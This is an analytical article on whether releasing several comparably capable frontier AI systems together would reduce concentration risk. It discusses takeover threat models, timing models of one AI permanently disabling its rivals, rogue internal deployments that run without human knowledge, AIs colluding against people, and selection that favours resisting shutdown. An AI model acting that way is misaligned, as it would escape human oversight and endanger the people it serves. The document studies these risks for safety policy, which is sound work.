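# Simultaneous deployment of several frontier AI systems as a safety policy

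## What simultaneous deployment means and who has proposed it

Simultaneous deployment is a proposed safety policy for artificial intelligence (AI) in which rival developers would deliberately release several separately developed, comparably capable AI systems together, so that no single system or owner gets far ahead of the rest. The policy concerns frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. No government or group of developers has adopted a full version of it. Most writing in its favour defends a looser idea, a world with many powerful AI systems, and it is far from obvious how much of that defence applies to a rule about release dates.

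Simultaneous deployment is meant to reduce concentration risk, the danger that one AI system, or the few people who control it, gains power that nobody else can check. The owner might abuse that power, or the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, when nothing else is strong enough to stop it. Defenders of the policy hope that releasing several systems of similar strength together would address both dangers, because each owner would face rivals with similar tools and a misaligned system would face others that could detect or resist it.

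### Three versions of the policy

The simplest version is a common release date, before which no participating developer may release its system. Suppose one company finishes a system in March, a rival finishes a similar one in August, and both have agreed to release on 1 September. The public gets both systems on the same day, but the first company's lead, the time its rival needs to reach its present capability, may not have shrunk. A release date alone does not stop the company from improving its system all summer or using it within the company (internal deployment). On 1 September it may release a system that its rival will not match until February.

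A second version adds a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable a system may be at a given time. The first company could then release only a system at or below a level that its rival can also reach, so the two releases would match in capability as well as timing. This agreement would be much harder to make and enforce, because somebody has to define capability, measure it, and find out whether a developer is keeping a stronger system in reserve.

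In the third version, several systems are released together and then stay in service at similar strength, with each able to inspect the others' work and report faults. The more ambitious safety claims depend on this version, because a shared release date does not by itself make systems check one another. Someone must give each system the access it needs and a reason to report, and someone must act on the reports. If one system falls behind or its owner withdraws it, the checking becomes weaker.

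Unlike all of these, present practice lets each developer release when it chooses, subject to some review. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for pre-release review, meaning testing by a government or independent body before a system may be released. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Although the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or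 preclearance, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Even if that is right, review of this kind handles each release separately, so two companies that submit their models three months apart and wait equally long for an answer will still release three months apart.

### One dominant system or several

Writers on the subject distinguish a unipolar world, which one AI system or project dominates, from a multipolar one, in which several have comparable power. The dominant power is usually called a singleton. One of several contenders would become a singleton by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological or other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this advantage depends on circumstances,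 since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it.

The policy is limited because a balance among systems could prevent any of them from dominating and still leave each able to do terrible harm. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, give the example of an AI that quickly kills everybody with a biological virus or a very large cobalt bomb. They think many AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent or contain such an act, but this depends on surveillance and defence working, which equal strength alone does not ensure.

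In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, participants debated how large a jump in productivity would give one project a decisive advantage. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project could succeed without outproducing everybody, by aiming at a narrow target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing what it did not make. Christiano thought theft on that scale would bring serious repercussions, and that the answer depended on whether capabilities might jump rapidly and unexpectedly.

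The blogger Beren, who calls the two outcomes "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism", argues that a leader can run away from the field by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead. If leader and follower both double every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every week, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings and makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. Beren leans towards the multipolar outcome because training a successor system commonly takes three to six months and returns to research effort appear to be diminishing. He concedes, however, that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining could improve itself much faster.

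Beren also argues, by analogy with multiplayer strategy games, that a small early advantage need not compound until one system overpowers the rest. In these games, a leading player can beat any one opponent but not a coalition of them, and opponents who can see this combine in time. The analogy supports the case for systems of comparable strength, though Beren admits that historical states had more trouble communicating than players do and often wanted things other than relative power.

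### Two arguments for having many systems

The idea that AIs might police one another is much older than today's frontier systems. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* describes the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name as the earliest influential statement of this way of thinking. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a participant in Grace's reading group, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that humans will probably be unable to monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor one another under a constitution that each has an interest in upholding.

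The science-fiction writer David Brin has made the fullest argument of this kind, under the name "reciprocal accountability". His late-2000s essay, which IEET published as *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, starts from the claim that every mind is prone to delusion and none can cure itself. Brin argues that markets, democracy, science and courts work because they get people to find one another's errors. He expects AIs to have delusions too, so he thinks the safest arrangement is a great diversity of AIs competing vigorously under civil rules. He compares this to how ordinary citizens already live with human experts, watching them argue without being able to follow their work.

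Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, adds three requirements for the scheme. The top AIs must be separate individuals, because systems controlled by one corporation or politburo cannot be rivals. They must be rewarded for exposing rivals' faults, for example with memory, processing power or access to real-world resources. And an AI that grows large while behaving well should reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, so that competition stays fair. Brin expects some AIs to cheat, and agrees with a reader who warned of an arms race and wrote that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin (2026) concedes that flat, competitive societies may be less stable than pyramids of power, but argues for them on the grounds that they are far more creative.

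Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, objected early on that an AI might have no motive to care about an invitation to join civilization. Humans respond to such invitations because they evolved in social groups over millions of years, and a machine would not automatically share that trait. The Foresight Institute replied that gratitude does not matter, because membership brings advantages so great that a rational AI would have no other choice. This holds only if no system can do better alone. A system with a decisive advantage could, so Brin's scheme needs its members to be roughly equal, although none of the three requirements concerns when systems are released.

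In December 2015, OpenAI's founders argued instead for distributing AI among many people. The company's announcement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Co-chair Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold a unique power. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* records that Musk also described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said that "probably many is good". Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes the other co-chair, Sam Altman, speaking in the Levy interview against a single entity a million times more powerful than any human.

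*Should AI Be Open* answers with a parable in which eminent people try to stop any country from monopolizing atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. The parable assumes that attack is far easier than defence. Where defence can keep up, wide access looks much better. Which of these holds for AI is a factual question that the 2015 argument left open. Wide access also differs from simultaneous deployment. If a billion people held copies of one company's model, power would in one sense be more widely spread, but there would be no second, separately built system to catch the first one's faults.

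### The "net of AIs"

Turchin and colleagues include this family of ideas in their classification of AI safety measures. They call a measure "local" if it makes one particular AI safe and "global" if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous, and they sort the global ones largely by how many AIs will exist. Humanity could ban advanced AI, let the first superintelligent AI prevent all others, rely on a net of AIs that act as police, or make humans part of the AI itself. They name Musk as the most prominent backer of the net and trace its police function to Brin.

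In their account a net protects people in two ways. Its combined intelligence exceeds that of any single rogue member, so it can suppress one as an immune system suppresses a cancerous cell. And because its members have different final goals, a mistake in one set of goals does not determine everyone's future. For this to work, there must be many superhuman AIs with different goals, and all must find cooperation worthwhile, have a peaceful way to settle conflicts and see a benefit in policing newcomers. The proposers call the result a "Multipolar Singleton", an accurate name because its many members coordinate well enough to act as one. That coordination should somewhat worry defenders of the policy, since AIs that can act together against a rogue can presumably also act together against people.

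The paper mentions simultaneity as something that might happen. If teams share ideas, data and results, many of them will approach self-improving AI at about the same time. More teams would also make near-ties more likely, and the paper gives the example of the first two telephone patent applications, which arrived within three hours of each other in 1876. It estimates that there were around 100 AI teams in 2019, with about ten companies doing most of the research, and concludes that there might be no need for more. It also cites work by Bostrom and colleagues in which fewer teams meant less overall risk, because a larger field is more likely to include a careless team.

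They discuss deliberately starting many AIs together only once, and there they mean a single team launching variants of its own system. They expect unpredictable consequences and would keep the measure as a backup in case control of the first AI fails. None of these routes involves rival companies agreeing on a launch date. They say the main question is how the world would reach a net at all, and whether the net would then last, collapse into war or shrink to a dictatorship of one AI. They conclude that Eric Drexler's approach, in which superintelligence takes the form of many services, is among the most promising.

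### What present-day defenders ask for

Recent advocates of plural AI mostly want many systems to exist and seldom say when developers should release them. Naam, a technologist and novelist, contrasts a "Singleton" future, whose safety depends on the right people building the right machine first, with a "Plural" one of broad access and distributed checks. Naam argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so those who would accept a singleton carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden, but it supports open access and competition in general, and does not obviously rule out one company releasing a year ahead of everyone else. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* likewise argues for taking decentralized scenarios seriously and looks for technologies that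 might lead to them.

Beren is more ambivalent. If no single AI takes control, people can learn from a first powerful AI that turns out badly and build the next one better. But competition may favour AIs that spend nothing on human welfare, so that even a well-aligned population drifts away from alignment. Beren also points out that measures which stop a misaligned AI from seizing control would equally stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. Beren's conclusion on timing is almost the opposite of the policy, because it gives someone who thinks any singleton would be bad a reason to race even without hope of winning, since a close pursuer shortens the time in which the winner could take over. Simultaneous deployment also tries to keep the gap between developers small, but does so by having the leader wait.

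Qi's economics paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models competing firms that gain by moving first and do not bear the full cost of an unsafe release. Qi finds that these firms release earlier than would be best for society, and that a minimum quality standard, one of several remedies compared along with mandatory delays, can produce the socially best timing. These remedies are meant to prevent premature release and would not necessarily lead rivals to release on the same date. The same is true of pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Several pacing proposals appeared in 2026.

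The whole policy has no working example, so the evidence for and against it has to come from its parts. Simply releasing the systems on the same date could do some good even if a few of the following conditions failed, but keeping them in service to check one another would require all of them.

1. The leader's advantage is small enough for a shared date to matter, counting what the leader gains from its system before release.
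2. Rival systems are able to detect and resist one another's misconduct, and in practice do so.
3. Having several systems spreads power among people, beyond the handful of companies that own them.
4. The systems fail independently, without common-cause failures, in which one shared source brings down several at once.
5. The systems do not collude, that is, cooperate by explicit agreement or tacit mutual adjustment against the interests of the people they serve.
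6. The prospect of a shared date does not make the race between developers faster or more careless.
7. Competing developers can lawfully agree on when to release.
8. Somebody can enforce the agreement, including against developers who never joined it.

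## How a developer's lead limits what a shared release date can do

Releasing several AI systems together can stop any one of them from dominating only if they are close in power, which a shared release date does not guarantee. How much a given lead matters depends on how fast capabilities are growing.

Suppose that a single number can express capability, that every developer's capability doubles every d months, and that the leader is L months ahead of the follower. The leader's system is then more capable by a factor of 2^(L/d), whatever release date they share. A three-month lead gives a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, as in Beren's example, and 8 if it doubles every month.

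The model leaves out a lot. There is no agreed unit of capability, so nobody can say whether a factor of 1.4 would be decisive in a conflict or barely noticeable. L can change, since followers copy methods and hire away staff, and leaders sometimes pursue the wrong idea. A leader also has a different L over each rival, including rivals that never joined the agreement. The formula omits computing power, although a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good system. Growth also may not be steady. If both developers start doubling twice as fast on the same day, the factor between them stays the same and the follower needs only half as long to close it. But if a developer speeds up only on reaching a certain level of capability, the leader gets there first and its advantage grows until the follower gets there too.

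### The models in *The Polarity Problem*

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with time alone in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether one system or several would end up in power if somebody built artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that plan strategically and seek power, and they tentatively judge several to be safer. Their basic model, the Lag-Attack-Defense model, has four parameters:

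- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI then needs to prepare and execute an attack that permanently disables any rival without a defence.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AGI needs to put such a defence in place.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.

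The first AGI can strike once it has completed its takeoff and prepared an attack, at time TT + AT. The second starts later by a lag, LT, and is safe once it has completed its own takeoff and prepared a defence, at time LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time (TT) cancels, so the first AGI dominates if AT < LT + DT. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, the second AGI survives only if it is less than 27 days behind. If it is three months behind, it survives only if an attack takes more than three months plus the time needed to defend.

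If defence takes longer than attack, the first AGI to act wins even if all the systems are deployed at exactly the same time, so simultaneous deployment would not help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence may well take longer. In computer security, an attacker needs one hole that the defender has not found and fixed, and if each side finds one hole, they will probably find different ones. A defender who invests enough to find nearly all the holes does much better, so the balance may tip towards defence as spending grows.

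Since nobody knows the true values, the paper uses probabilities. Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half the attack time might reasonably estimate at least a 92% chance that one AGI dominates. If the lag averages 60 days, attack takes six days and defence takes three, domination is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and attack takes 30, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These are worked examples, not forecasts, but they show how strongly the outcome can depend on the lag.

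Takeoff time cancels out in the paper's model, which conflicts with Bostrom's argument that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, one project has a six-month lead, and progress is slow for nine months before a fast three-month stretch to superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stretch. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this makes no difference in their model, because only timing decides whether an attack succeeds. They accept that it would matter if the odds depended on relative capability. That assumption seems more realistic, since a much more capable system would presumably also need less time to plan an attack, and the doubling time would then matter again.

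In this paper, an AGI is "released" once it is pursuing its goals autonomously, whether its designers allowed this or it escaped. A system doing unsupervised research inside its company is therefore already released, even if the public cannot use it yet. A shared release date would change the lag only if it stopped the leader's system from running autonomously anywhere, rather than just keeping it off the market. Such a date would lengthen the leader's takeoff and could cancel the lag, in which case only the attack and defence times would matter.

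In the later models, the AGIs choose whether to attack based on their beliefs and expected gains. If a failed attack leaves an AGI no worse off than holding back, any chance of success makes attacking worthwhile, so in these models the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Allowing the follower to attack changes little, because its attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. Adding uncertainty about who is ahead, or adding more AGIs, matters more. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, since a rival may already be preparing to strike. With many AGIs, an attacker must beat every rival in time while dividing its resources among them.

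Developers could give defence a head start by automating the search for security holes, limit the resources any project can use, increase what a system loses from a failed attack, design systems that gain only a limited amount from winning, or keep each system unsure of its rank. Having more projects would shorten the lag, but the authors hesitate over this because more projects also make it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking AGI or to catch and disable it. Simultaneous deployment avoids that objection because it shortens the lag by holding the leader back, without adding projects. However, it may reduce the systems' uncertainty about their rank, because developers who promise to match one another must compare their systems, and the systems could learn the result.

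These models assume that the AGIs interact only once and cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the second assumption by arguing that a follower that makes concessions has no assurance that the leader will not attack anyway. The models therefore describe an extreme case, in which one system can permanently disable another, and are a poor guide to ordinary commercial competition.

### What the leader can do while it waits

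*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The little public information it found about the practice suggests that long waits before release are not new. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 but made it publicly available only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. More recently, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic seems to have used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI seems to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

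The main risk described in the primer is a loop in which a company uses its best system for AI research, the research produces a better system, and the company then uses that one for research. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing needed to reach a given performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year and suppose that using an AI system as a researcher raises this to ninefold. The company would then make what had been a year's progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but going from threefold to ninefold only doubles the growth rate. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, and the same progress would take four months.

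Even a doubling of the leader's rate of progress can widen its lead substantially. Suppose again that the leader is three months ahead and that both developers double their capability every six months. They agree to wait six months before releasing anything, so that the follower can catch up. If internal use halves the leader's doubling time and the follower gets no such help, the leader's system is about 2.8 times as capable as the follower's on release day, up from 1.4 times when the wait began. The follower would then need nine months to reach the leader's release-day level, three times the original gap.

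Whether internal use speeds research up that much is disputed. METR, an organisation that independently evaluates frontier systems, studied Anthropic's internal data this autumn. Its central estimate, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also reports that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Separately, Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa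 (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues from this that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation for the faster progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents then. Anthropic's models began improving twice as fast in late 2025, which may simply be the same technique arriving later. Which explanation is right matters for a shared release date, because a new technique gives each developer a single boost that the follower also gets in time, while help from AI systems that do research goes first to whoever has the best AI and may keep growing.

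While it waits, the leader can also run its system on a far larger scale than any customer could. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies already devote something like 10,000 times as much computing to their own use of their systems as ordinary users get. That figure is rough, but it suggests an inequality between companies and users that would remain even if every developer had an identical model.

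Release day also does not give everyone else what the developer has. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or change production systems. Customers get metered and logged access through a fixed interface. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the primer's definition and holds that a model that does AI research inside its company matters whether or not the public can also use it. That seems right, so a developer's internal advantage does not end on the common release date.

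Waiting may even put the follower at a disadvantage. Once a system is on the market, rivals can test it, use it in their own work and train cheaper models on its answers (distillation), but they can do none of this while everyone waits. Some researchers expect developers to hold systems back even without a shared date. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and only 20% expected public release. One predicted that companies would sell distilled versions and never release the original. Others pointed to commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting, which work against secrecy. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, but a shared release date would give a company that prefers secrecy a respectable reason to hold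 its system back.

### How large the gaps are now

On public measures, the lead has passed from one developer to another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By nostalgebraist's reading of it, OpenAI sped up in 2024, overtook its rivals and stayed ahead for a while, until Anthropic later sped up and overtook it. This is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's lead did not become too large for a rival to close. The gap between two developers may also vary with the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three of its four metrics but not on the fourth, which allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

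Leads can also open very quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months. A rival that had been level with Anthropic and kept to the ordinary trend would have ended up about six months behind. The analysis suggests that the jump may prove temporary if it came from an unusually large training run, and that Anthropic's own test results may overstate the model's abilities. Even so, if two developers are level when they sign an agreement, one may be ahead two months later.

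Public scores leave out unreleased models, which all the big developers have. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. No public release date can postpone that danger. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two internal Anthropic models on METR's chart with public models of the same date. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. This gap is small, but dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one underlying model, so the comparison cannot show how far ahead the next, unreleased generation is.

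OpenAI has been more open about its next generation. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki, published a chart of the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The chart includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

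METR's analysis of these data covers 13 models and leaves the internal one out of its fitted trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A three-month lead along OpenAI's own curve therefore meant a loss about 0.006 lower before February 2026 and means one about 0.039 lower now. If the faster pace holds, agreements that allow a lead of a few months allow a much larger gap in loss than they would have in 2025.

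There are good reasons not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold speed-up in capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The capability indexes also do not show the break that appears in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss is also a poor way to compare companies because, as Mowshowitz explains, scores depend on the training data and on how each developer splits text into units. The analysis therefore bears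 on how fast OpenAI is moving but does not establish how far it is ahead of anyone.

Forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break has a mundane cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and quickly caught up. This may well be right. If so, it is not reassuring for a policy built on waiting, because progress held up for two years can arrive within months.

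### Which versions narrow the lead

The table compares the versions of the policy using the earlier example, with a three-month lead, a six-month doubling time and a six-month wait. The ceiling is the leader's capability at the start of the wait, which the follower reaches after three months. In this example, internal use doubles the leader's speed where the rules allow it to help.

| Rule during the wait | Leader's advantage in released systems | Leader's advantage in best systems held |
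|---|---|---|
| Common date, no research gain from internal use | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Common date, with research gain from internal use | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Ceiling on released systems only | none | 2.8 times |
| Ceiling on internal systems as well | none | none |

A shared release date alone does not narrow the lead and may widen it, though the public can see the gap on release day if the leader releases its best system. A ceiling that covers only released systems is worse in one way, because the public sees two equal products while one company holds a system nearly three times as capable. Only a ceiling that also limits what developers train and use internally closes the gap. The third version of the policy, in which the systems stay in service and check one another, needs that ceiling to last beyond the first release.

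Developers could continue their research even under a ceiling on internal systems. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train. A leader could then go far past its rival as soon as the ceiling rose, much as gw thinks OpenAI did after its two lost years. The agreement could limit this by raising the ceiling in small steps, and only once the follower has reached the current ceiling, so that the leader is never more than one step ahead.

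## Whether rival AI systems would hold each other in check

Even if an agreement kept several systems close in strength, they would restrain one another only if each could notice a rival's bid for power and had the means and a reason to resist it. The most developed thinking about this kind of restraint is balance-of-power theory, which comes from the study of states. The theory is a natural guide, but its record among states is worse than its reputation suggests.

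### Balance-of-power theory

Balancing means that weaker powers arm themselves (internal balancing) or find allies (external balancing) to stop the strongest from dominating. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard modern form in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Waltz held that balancing requires only that no authority stands above the states and that the states want to survive. With no authority to protect it, a state has to worry about any neighbour strong enough to conquer it. It could instead join the stronger side (bandwagoning), but it would then depend on the winner's goodwill. Balance results from each state looking after itself, so no state has to value it for its own sake. This makes the theory attractive to people who doubt that AI systems will be benevolent.

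Balance-of-power theory predicts that leading states will resist a bid for domination and that this resistance will usually succeed, so that most systems of states contain two or more great powers. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, separate these two claims, since states might resist every time and still lose. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, likewise distinguishes theories of balancing from theories of power balances, and judges that four then-recent books give strong evidence against treating balance as the normal condition of international politics.

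Neither claim implies that a balanced world is peaceful. Waltz thought two great powers were safer than many, because each has to watch only the other, cannot leave the job to an ally and is less likely to misjudge who threatens it. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that more powers are safer, because each has less attention to spare for any single quarrel and an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines the clear cases of three great powers and concludes that three is worse than either two or many and more prone to devastating wars. Those cases are few and none is modern, but a common release might well cover only three or four companies, so advocates of such a release should not assume that a third system makes a pair more stable.

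A. F. K. Organski, who founded power transition theory in 1958, argued that an even distribution of power makes war more likely, that a clear imbalance best preserves peace, and that the danger comes from strong but dissatisfied challengers. If this applied to AI, releasing several equally powerful systems together would make conflict more likely. It may not apply, because Organski had in mind states that resent the existing order, and whether an AI system would resent anything depends on the goals it ends up with. Still, the theory is a useful warning that preventing one system from dominating is a different aim from avoiding conflict between systems.

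The period since the Soviet Union collapsed fits poorly with Waltz's theory. About two decades into it, according to *Unrest Assured*, the United States had a military an order of magnitude more powerful than any other and accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, yet no alliance of great powers had formed against it. Waltz called the situation unnatural. Others took it as evidence that one clearly dominant power keeps the peace, since nobody gains by challenging it. Even if they are right, this offers little comfort about AI, because a dominant system could go unchallenged and still treat people badly.

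### The historical record

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory on eight cases outside modern Europe, where scholars had developed it. The companion book's chapters cover the Assyrian Middle East, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and the rise of Rome (two chapters). According to Kaufman and colleagues, these cases repeatedly ended in hegemony (domination by one state).

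Wohlforth and colleagues correctly point out that one good counterexample is enough to refute a universal law, and they have eight. But their results can't be used to estimate how often balancing works, because they deliberately excluded modern Europe, the theory's best case. The record is mixed even within China. According to Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China*, the warring states balanced successfully against the kingdoms of Wei and Qi when these were rising, but later failed against Qin, which unified the country.

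Wohlforth and colleagues found that hegemony was likely when the rising state could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest added to its power, and when no new great power arrived from outside. Both conditions could hold more strongly for AI systems than they did for empires. A captured data centre could run extra copies of the captor's system the same day, whereas a conquered province may rebel and needs a garrison. Russia and the United States entered the European contest from its edges and helped to restore the balance of power, but a new AI developer needs enormous computing power before it can affect it.

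Kaufman and colleagues also list several reasons why states might fail to resist in time. Resistance burdens the states that resist but benefits everyone, so each state is tempted to leave it to the others. States may not know which rival is the real threat, or may help a distant one against a nearer one and so make it easier for the distant one to dominate. An ambitious power can buy off potential opponents one at a time. Reforms that would make a threatened state stronger often hurt powerful people within it, who block them. And a coalition of small states tends to fragment when it faces an empire larger than any of its members. That last point weakens Beren's analogy with strategy games, in which weaker players combine against the leader, and it suggests that one near-equal rival may be a better check than several weak ones.

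### What the theory requires of AI systems

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, concedes that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. It is unclear whether AI systems want to survive, as states do. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, suggests that selection among systems may keep reinforcing a goal of not being switched off. That goal would give a system a reason to balance against rivals, but it is also a trait that safety researchers want to avoid.

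AI systems could restrain one another only if they were comparably strong, could detect a bid for power, and had the time and willingness to respond. Defence would also have to be not much harder than attack. A shared release date helps make the systems comparably strong only if it comes with a limit on the strength of the systems that developers use internally, and it does little to meet the other conditions.

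AI systems would find it harder to detect a rival's preparations for an attack than states do, since states can count one another's tanks by satellite. An AI system's preparations might consist entirely of computation on its own company's servers. A rival system that can reach only the released version, through the same interface as any customer, would see none of it. Given METR's finding that the company hosting the agents might miss a rogue deployment, a competitor's system outside the company would almost certainly miss one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* reasonably argues that many organisations together will put more effort into red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its faults) than a single one would, and adds that the public often finds faults in a released model that extensive internal testing missed. This helps people catch bad behaviour in released products, but it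 would not reveal an attack being prepared on a private server.

The time available to respond depends on how early the attack is detected. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the second AGI starts building a defence as soon as it can, without waiting for signs of an attack. A system that waits for evidence, and notices the preparations s days after they begin, survives only if s + DT < AT, where DT and AT are again the times needed for defence and attack. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes three, the system has to notice within 27 days. If the attack takes six days, it has to notice within three, minus any time people need to authorise the response.

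Wu is more optimistic about how much time rivals would have. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Wu concludes that turning a breakthrough into power takes a long time, and that rivals can usually become strong enough to block domination sooner than the leader can become strong enough to dominate. This fits the nuclear case fairly well, but the Soviet Union had four years to build its own bomb, and the United States chose not to use its monopoly to prevent that. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Wu, provisionally judging that defence may well take longer than attack. Neither work measures how long either would take for an AI system.

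Each system's willingness to respond to a rogue system can fall as the number of systems rises, as the volunteer's dilemma in game theory shows. Suppose that any of n systems could stop the rogue alone, that stopping it is worth b to every system, and that each system that acts bears a loss of c. If all of them choose independently and in the same way, the equilibrium probability that none acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When c is a fifth of b, this probability is 4% with two systems and about 13% with five. Brin's proposal to reward AIs for exposing one another's faults addresses this problem, because a large enough reward makes acting worthwhile whatever the others do. A system might also collude with the rogue for a share of the gains.

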